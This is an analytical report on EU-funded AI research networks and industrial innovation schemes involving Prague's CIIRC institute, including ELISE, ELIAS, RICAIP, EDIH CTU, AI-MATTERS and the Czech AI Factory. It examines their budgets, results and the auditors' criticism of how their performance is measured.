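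According to the final summary in CORDIS's *European Learning and Intelligent Systems Excellence*, ELISE recruited 434 doctoral students and postdocs, more than twice its target of 200, from over 8,000 applicants, and supported 32 projects by small companies. Neither the summary nor CIIRC's own account gives the number of senior researchers who travelled under the programme, where they went or what came of the visits. Blaauwbroek's acknowledgement shows that the programme supported at least one researcher who worked with a group at CIIRC, but not whether the programme as a whole succeeded.

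The host institutions of ELISE's 434 recruits must have paid most of the cost of their doctoral study. Even if ELISE had spent its entire budget on the recruits, each would have received less than €28,000, far too little for several years of study. ELISE organised the selection and the contacts between sites. It also helped ELLIS set up permanent committees to run the doctoral programme, which continued after the grant ended. This is probably ELISE's most lasting result, and CIIRC benefits from it through the ELLIS unit.

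### VISION and the work of coordination

VISION had to get the four networks to work together. CORDIS's *Value and Impact through Synergy, Interaction and coOperation of Networks of AI* names only two of VISION's partners, CIIRC and Inria, as having ties to both CLAIRE and ELLIS. Such ties would have been useful in a project meant to bridge the two groups, and may help explain why an institute of CIIRC's size was one of only nine partners.

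After a review in its third year, VISION focused on a common visual identity for the networks, a map of European AI research and regular meetings between the networks' managers. It also supported a joint research agenda led by TAILOR and ELISE. According to the AI-on-Demand Platform's *Know Your European AI Networks of Excellence!* (2024), CIIRC led the production of a series of animated videos and interviews about the networks. Eva Doležalová headed the institute's team.

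VISION was never meant to do research, so it is better judged by whether the four networks cooperated more than they would have without it. The joint agenda is some evidence that they did, but the videos and the list of meetings provide little evidence either way.

### From ELISE to ELIAS and ELLIOT

CIIRC continues much of its ELISE work in ELIAS, which runs from 2023 to 2027. The University of Trento coordinates the project, which has €11 million for research on AI and sustainability, including models of extreme weather and ways to reduce the cost of computing. CIIRC announced that it was the only Czech participant among 34 partners in 17 countries. Its share is €477,750, somewhat above the average. Šivic, who leads the Czech part, said the institute would have an important role in expanding the network. The project also supports exchanges for young researchers and encourages them to found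 companies.

ELIAS has promised to measure its success partly by the number of new collaborations between institutions, according to CORDIS's *Exploring sustainable AI solutions for society and for individuals*. If its final report breaks that number down by partner, the figures will be better evidence of CIIRC's contribution than anything ELISE published.

euROBIN, the robotics network, runs from 2022 to 2026 and organises competitions that also reward cooperation. Teams put parts of their robots' software into a shared repository, and a team earns credit both for its own performance and for that of other teams that reuse its work. The European Commission's *Networks of Excellence* presents this as a way to make progress in robotics measurable. The design deals with a real problem, since a robotics group usually has little to gain from making its software easy for rivals to use. CIIRC is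 a partner, but the Commission's description doesn't single out the work of any institution.

ELSA is the closest of these networks to AI safety research. ELLIS announced in August 2022 that ELSA would receive about €7.5 million from the EU and €2.5 million from Britain and Switzerland. CORDIS lists planned ELSA reports on the robustness and safety of AI systems and on decisions in which a person stays involved. CTU joined only in 2025, so ELSA's earlier results should not be credited to it. Its membership covers the whole university, not just CIIRC.

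CIIRC's largest recent share of grant money is in ELLIOT, the joint project on large AI models. The institute receives €937,500 between 2025 and 2029, nearly twice its share of ELIAS. CLARA, the brain-research centre, is more like RICAIP than like these networks.

The institute's move from ELISE to ELIAS suggests that belonging to one network helps an institute join the next, since partners already know each other when a new call opens. Šivic's reputation would explain the move equally well, as he had European partners before any of these grants.

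### What the publication counts can show

The European Commission says that it has invested more than €100 million in the networks and that the first generation produced close to 4,000 high-quality publications. The Commission chose and funded these projects, so its assessment is not independent.

The figure of 4,000 publications also doesn't show how much more the members published because of the networks. The 2020 call paid out about €50 million, or €12,500 per publication, and that money also had to cover exchanges, training, meetings and support for companies. A single paper often takes a researcher many months, so most of the publications must have had other funding as well, as the papers by Urban's group did.

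The networks may have had more influence on what the EU funds next. Their joint research agenda fed into the funding roadmap of the association ADRA, which informs the topics of EU calls. For an institute that depends on grants, a say in those topics could be worth more than its share of TAILOR. CIIRC belonged to both networks that led the work on the agenda, but it is unclear from the published summaries whether its researchers helped write it.

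## The innovation hub, the testing facilities and the AI Factory

Prague received much more money for industrial equipment, and later for letting companies use it, than the research networks brought CIIRC. The equipment came through RICAIP, and the later schemes for companies all use it to some degree.

### RICAIP and the Prague testbed

RICAIP, the Research and Innovation Centre on Advanced Industrial Production, began in September 2019. CIIRC coordinated it and founded it with CEITEC, a research centre at Brno University of Technology, and two German centres in Saarbrücken, DFKI and the mechatronics centre ZeMA. The partners had been preparing a joint centre since 2017, according to Brno University of Technology's *RICAIP project started. It connects artificial intelligence with industrial robotics*. Their Horizon 2020 grant came from Teaming, a scheme that links institutions in countries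 with weaker research systems to strong partners abroad. A Commission official said at the time that only one proposal in fifteen won funding (quoted in RICAIP, 2019).

The Horizon grant was worth €15 million, and Technický týdeník put the complementary Czech grant at almost €35 million. The final total for all partners was €48 million, according to DFKI's *AI in the Physical World at the Core of RICAIP Days 2026* (2026).

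Much of the money went into the experimental production lines, or testbeds. The partners wanted to link them to study distributed production, in which a company orders individual steps from different sites and so doesn't need to own every machine that makes its product. Software plans the work across the sites as if they were one factory.

The refurbished Prague testbed opened in 2022. According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, which covers the project up to October 2024, RICAIP had four tenure-track researchers, who worked with the partners on trial applications. The summary also lists internships, seminars and visits by politicians, but it doesn't report whether distributed production was faster or cheaper than production at one site.

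RICAIP held its final conference in June 2026, with its future funding still unsettled. The testbeds and working relationships remain. Its director, Tilman Becker, called the search for a sustainable format "an ongoing process", and Mařík said the partners were working on the infrastructure's long-term future. The partners had earlier applied for a place on the Czech list of large research infrastructures. The plan in 2026 was to turn the centre into a technology transfer platform and set up a fund, INNOBRIDGE, to help bring research to market, according to CIIRC CTU's *RICAIP Days 2026 to showcase project results, the future of industrial AI*.

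The praise at the conference came from the partners and companies close to the institute. One speaker, the head of Siemens in the Czech Republic, had received a CIIRC medal at RICAIP's launch. His support shows that a large manufacturer values the testbed, but DFKI's account of the event does not include the number of companies that had used it.

### EDIH CTU and "test before invest"

EDIH CTU, the university's innovation hub, opened in January 2023 with its headquarters at CIIRC. It serves smaller companies, somewhat larger firms known as small mid-caps, and public bodies. The European Digital Innovation Hubs Network's *EDIH CTU* lists its geographical scope as national. The hub offers training, contacts and help finding funding.

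Its most distinctive service is "test before invest". A client brings a problem, the hub's experts build or try out a solution, and the client then decides whether to pay for a full version. Czech Technical University in Prague (2025) describes several cases from the first three years.

One client, ALAD CZ, wanted to weld tanks with robots. A welding robot normally needs a program for each product, and someone has to write or adjust it when the design changes. With the hub's support, the company developed software that generates a safe path for the robot from a tank's technical documentation. Production staff then have less to prepare before welding, and programming mistakes are less likely.

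CIIRC's experts developed the ADAM chatbot for auditors at the Czech Ministry of Finance's Audit Authority, which checks projects that receive European money. The auditors work through thousands of pages of regulations and project documents, and they can ask the chatbot about this material instead of searching all of it by hand. They still need to check its answers against the original text, because chatbots can misstate a rule or miss an exception.

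Both are plausible uses of AI, and both clients had a clear problem. But the university's summary gives no figures for the hours saved, the errors avoided or the accuracy of ADAM's answers. It also covers only successes, chosen by the hub's coordinator.

The university says only that the hub worked with "dozens" of small and medium-sized companies. If that means about fifty, the first phase cost roughly €59,000 per company, although the budget also covered public bodies, training and events. An exact count would allow comparison with other hubs. For example, *Interim Evaluation of the Digital Europe Programme* (Simmonds, Zeqo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Estonian hub for AI and robotics had carried out 30 test-before-invest projects and trained around 600 people.

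The hub's first phase, from 2023 to 2025, had a budget of €2.96 million. The EU and the Czech Ministry of Industry and Trade each paid almost exactly half, and CIIRC received €607,760, according to CIIRC CTU's *EDIH CTU* page for that phase. The EU's contribution was well below the average of about €2.3 million for the 162 hubs that Simmonds and colleagues counted.

For 2026 to 2028 the budget fell by 16% to €2.48 million, and the Confederation of Industry is no longer a partner. CIIRC CTU's *EDIH CTU* page for the second phase lists the ministry's share as to be confirmed. In the first phase this share came from the National Recovery Plan, which was temporary, so the hub needed a new source of national funding.

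The hub has also taken on more work. A new AI Helpdesk advises companies and public bodies on the EU's AI Act, assesses the risks of their systems and helps with technical questions. The hub must also direct clients to testing facilities and AI Factories. Because it has less money per year, it will probably have to offer fewer or smaller test projects, unless the helpdesk can answer many questions at low cost.

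### AI-MATTERS and its discounts

AI-MATTERS is a European network of testing and experimentation facilities for manufacturing. It has 25 partners in eight countries and a budget of €60 million, half of it from the EU. CIIRC leads the Czech part, which also includes the technical universities in Brno and Ostrava. The Czech partners opened their call for applications in October 2024 and have CZK 200 million (about €8 million) to support services for small and medium-sized companies (Czech Technical University in Prague, 2024).

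The distinction between testing facilities for developers and hubs for adopters is hard to draw in practice. ALAD's welding software, for example, was a new product under development and would have suited a testing facility just as well.

A company that wants to use the Prague testbed first describes what it needs and sets the technical requirements. CIIRC then checks whether it must buy or rent anything and puts together a team. Agreeing on a contract takes about two months, half for the scope and budget and half for the business terms, including who will own the intellectual property.

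CIIRC CTU's *AI-MATTERS* call is open to businesses, including self-employed people, from the EU and from countries associated with the Digital Europe Programme. The call excludes firms in financial distress and those in which a public official owns at least 25%. Large companies pay the list price, while small and medium-sized ones can get a discount of up to 100%.

State-aid rules limit this support by restricting what governments may give to individual companies, so that subsidies don't distort competition. Small amounts are exempt under the "de minimis" rule, which since 2024 has allowed a company to receive up to €300,000 from one member state over three years. CIIRC usually counts half the cost of a service towards this limit, presumably because the other half comes directly from the EU.

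The Czech partners hoped to carry out up to 100 projects by 2027, which would average about CZK 2 million (€80,000) each. A fully discounted project of that size would use only €40,000 of a company's allowance. The limit should therefore rarely stop a typical project, though it could affect a company that has already received a lot of other aid. The paperwork may be a greater obstacle. Simmonds and colleagues found that state-aid rules and different overheads at each site made it difficult to set accessible prices, especially for customers from other countries.

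In May 2025, seven months after the call opened, CIIRC CTU's *AI-MATTERS* interview with the head of its office, Ondřej Beránek, reported six new commercial contracts at the institute, the latest known count. They included tests of a robotic cell for handling semi-finished products, AI in parts for autonomous vehicles, and the use of AI in making prefabricated bridge elements.

The target of 100 covers all three Czech universities, while the six contracts are Prague's alone. If Brno and Ostrava had each signed as many, the total would have been only 18. They are unlikely to have signed many more than Prague, because CIIRC receives about two-thirds of the EU's contribution to the Czech part. Demand may have grown later as companies heard about the offer, but the early figures suggest that the target was too ambitious.

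The partners also had less time than the target implied, because discounted projects under the Czech call had to finish by 30 June 2026. The deadline was probably set because the National Recovery Plan paid for half of the Czech budget, and the EU fund behind it closed in 2026. Without a replacement for that money, the Czech partners would find it hard to offer the same discounts for the rest of the project.

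The AI-MATTERS project most likely ends in December 2027. CIIRC CTU's project page gives its duration as January 2023 to December 2028, but also as 60 months, which would mean it ends in December 2027. Elsewhere the page gives the dates as 2023 to 2027, which matches the university's 2024 announcement.

### The Czech AI Factory

The newest scheme, the Czech AI Factory, started in Ostrava on 12 May 2026. IT4Innovations, the national supercomputing centre at the Technical University of Ostrava, leads a group of six institutions. It plans to buy a computer named KarolAIna with about 340 AI chips, according to Brno University of Technology's *BUT is part of the Czech AI Factory consortium* (2025). The expected performance is 850 petaflops, or 850 million billion calculations per second, in the kind of arithmetic that AI models use.

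KarolAIna didn't yet exist when the factory opened. IT4Innovations planned to invite bids at the end of August 2026, after consulting suppliers, because AI chips were scarce and delivery times were long. Until the computer arrives, users must rely on older Czech machines or computers elsewhere in the European network. EuroHPC, which pays half the cost, will receive half of KarolAIna's capacity, according to CIIRC CTU's *Czech Republic secures its own Artificial Intelligence Factory*.

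CIIRC CTU's *CZ AI Factory* page gives a total budget of €19.99 million, but this covers only the services. Czech Technical University in Prague (2026) lists a further €11.25 million to buy KarolAIna and €8.75 million to run it for five years. Together, the three amounts come to €39.99 million, which is consistent with the figure of nearly CZK 1 billion, or €40 million, in CIIRC CTU's *Czech AI Factory Launches* (2026).

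This also explains why the end dates differ. The services grant runs until April 2029, while Vondrák (2026), the director of IT4Innovations, gives the dates of the whole factory as 2026 to 2031.

CIIRC's share of the services grant is €2.7 million, a little over a quarter of the EU's contribution. The institute develops AI services for several fields, connects the factory with testbeds and industry, and helps build a national network of AI users and providers. Petr Kadera, who heads its department of intelligent systems for industry, is responsible for the manufacturing services. CTU's Faculty of Electrical Engineering also takes part, and its expert is in charge of public administration and cybersecurity.

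At the launch, the partners presented a voicebot for the 112 emergency line that asks callers for basic information and passes it to an operator. IT4Innovations and Brno University of Technology are developing it, so it is weak evidence of CIIRC's contribution. Work on it also began before the factory could have supported it, because the emergency service was already testing it by the time of the launch.

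### One testbed, several schemes

The Prague testbed links these projects. RICAIP equipped it, EDIH CTU offers its clients access to it, AI-MATTERS sells services on it, some at a discount, and the AI Factory is meant to connect its users to such facilities. Kadera leads CIIRC's part in both the hub and the factory. In June 2026 the hub and AI-MATTERS helped organise the open day for companies that followed RICAIP's final conference.

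Sharing makes sense because a separate robotic production line for each scheme would be wasteful, but it also makes the results hard to count. Suppose a small manufacturer gets advice from EDIH CTU, tests a robot through AI-MATTERS and later trains its model on KarolAIna. Each scheme can report one client, and RICAIP can report one user of its testbed. Together, the reports would show four beneficiaries, although only one company received help. If the company's sales then rose, all four could describe the increase as their success.

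Each grant is new public money, so anyone comparing costs with benefits would have to add up all the grants, including part of RICAIP's €48 million, but count the manufacturer only once among the benefits.

| Scheme | Years | Total budget | CIIRC's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| RICAIP | 2019–2026 | €48 million | not separately stated |
| EDIH CTU, first phase | 2023–2025 | €2.96 million | €0.61 million |
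| EDIH CTU, second phase | 2026–2028 | €2.48 million | not separately stated |
| AI-MATTERS, whole network | 2023–2027 | €60 million | €2.76 million from the EU |
| Czech AI Factory, services | 2026–2029 | €19.99 million | €2.70 million from the EU |
| KarolAIna, purchase and operation | 2026–2031 | €20 million | none |

Some of the services may also overlap. The AI Factory plans a helpdesk for companies without their own AI team, and EDIH CTU now has an AI Helpdesk. The two could complement each other if the hub sends harder technical questions to the factory. Otherwise, companies would have to work out which one to contact.

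CIIRC also coordinates the National Centre of Artificial Intelligence, which runs from May 2026 to December 2031 with funding from the Technology Agency of the Czech Republic, according to Brno University of Technology's *Národní centrum umělé inteligence*. The state contributes almost CZK 400 million, about €16 million. That is twice the Czech budget of AI-MATTERS and more than six times the renewed budget of EDIH CTU, though the centre runs for longer and has more partners. European schemes are therefore important to CIIRC, but Czech funding also lets it work with industry on a large scale.

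The centre may also provide better evidence of what companies want. Technický týdeník reports that the centre's large and medium-sized industrial partners receive no subsidy and bear a significant part of the costs. They probably expect something useful from the joint research, whereas a firm that accepts a 100% discount may simply be curious.

### What the auditors found

In May 2024 the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, reported that EU-funded AI infrastructure such as testing facilities had been slow to start, and that the European Commission had no proper system for monitoring how its AI investments performed. Because of the delays, the new facilities had not produced the expected results by the time of the audit (Pingen, 2024, *European Court of Auditors' Special Report on EU Efforts*).

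In its reply, the European Commission (2024) stated that the hubs and testing facilities were fully operational as of March 2024. The Czech experience fits the auditors' view better. The Czech partners in AI-MATTERS did not open their call until October 2024, and in May 2025 CIIRC wrote that its part of the network had become fully operational "over the past several months". The Commission may have meant that the European network existed, but in March 2024 a Czech company could not yet apply for the discounts.

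The auditors also recommended a single access point to help smaller companies find the right facility. The Commission agreed and proposed the innovation hubs for this role. The EU's national governments supported the idea in the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the European Court of Auditors' Special Report No 08/2024* (2024) and asked for a clearer division of work between the funding programmes. EDIH CTU's new duty to guide clients to the testing facilities and AI Factories follows this policy. CIIRC is well placed to do this because it takes part in the hub, the testing facilities and the AI Factory, although it also has an interest in sending clients to its own testbed.

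The Commission rejected the auditors' recommendation to set measurable performance targets specifically for AI. It argued that such targets would burden grant holders and might soon be out of date, and that the Digital Europe Programme already had three AI indicators. These measure joint investment in the testing facilities, how much companies use them, and the resulting uptake of AI. The governments agreed with the auditors that measurable targets were needed, but wanted to avoid extra paperwork. The Commission's concern about paperwork is reasonable, but measuring how much companies use the facilities would not solve the problem in Prague, where one company can appear in the figures of several schemes.

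In a separate audit of the EU fund behind the National Recovery Plan, the European Court of Auditors (2025) found that some countries had not directed the money to their main digital needs, and that the fund's indicators were poorly suited to measuring its contribution to the digital transition. The audit covered the fund across the EU, so it doesn't show that the Czech projects were a poor choice.

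Simmonds and colleagues evaluated the Digital Europe Programme up to 2024, in a study the Commission ordered from the consultancy Technopolis. They judged the programme's overall progress substantial, but found that its effects on the digitalisation of smaller companies and public bodies were still limited because many hubs had only recently begun to offer services.

Their survey of hub users was more encouraging. Of 249 respondents, 35% reported a high impact on their company's innovation, productivity and growth, and another 22% a medium one. About 80% of users said the hubs had met their needs effectively. These are users' own opinions, and satisfied clients may have been more likely to answer. Many had also received help for free or at a reduced price, so they could be satisfied with a service they would not have bought at full price.
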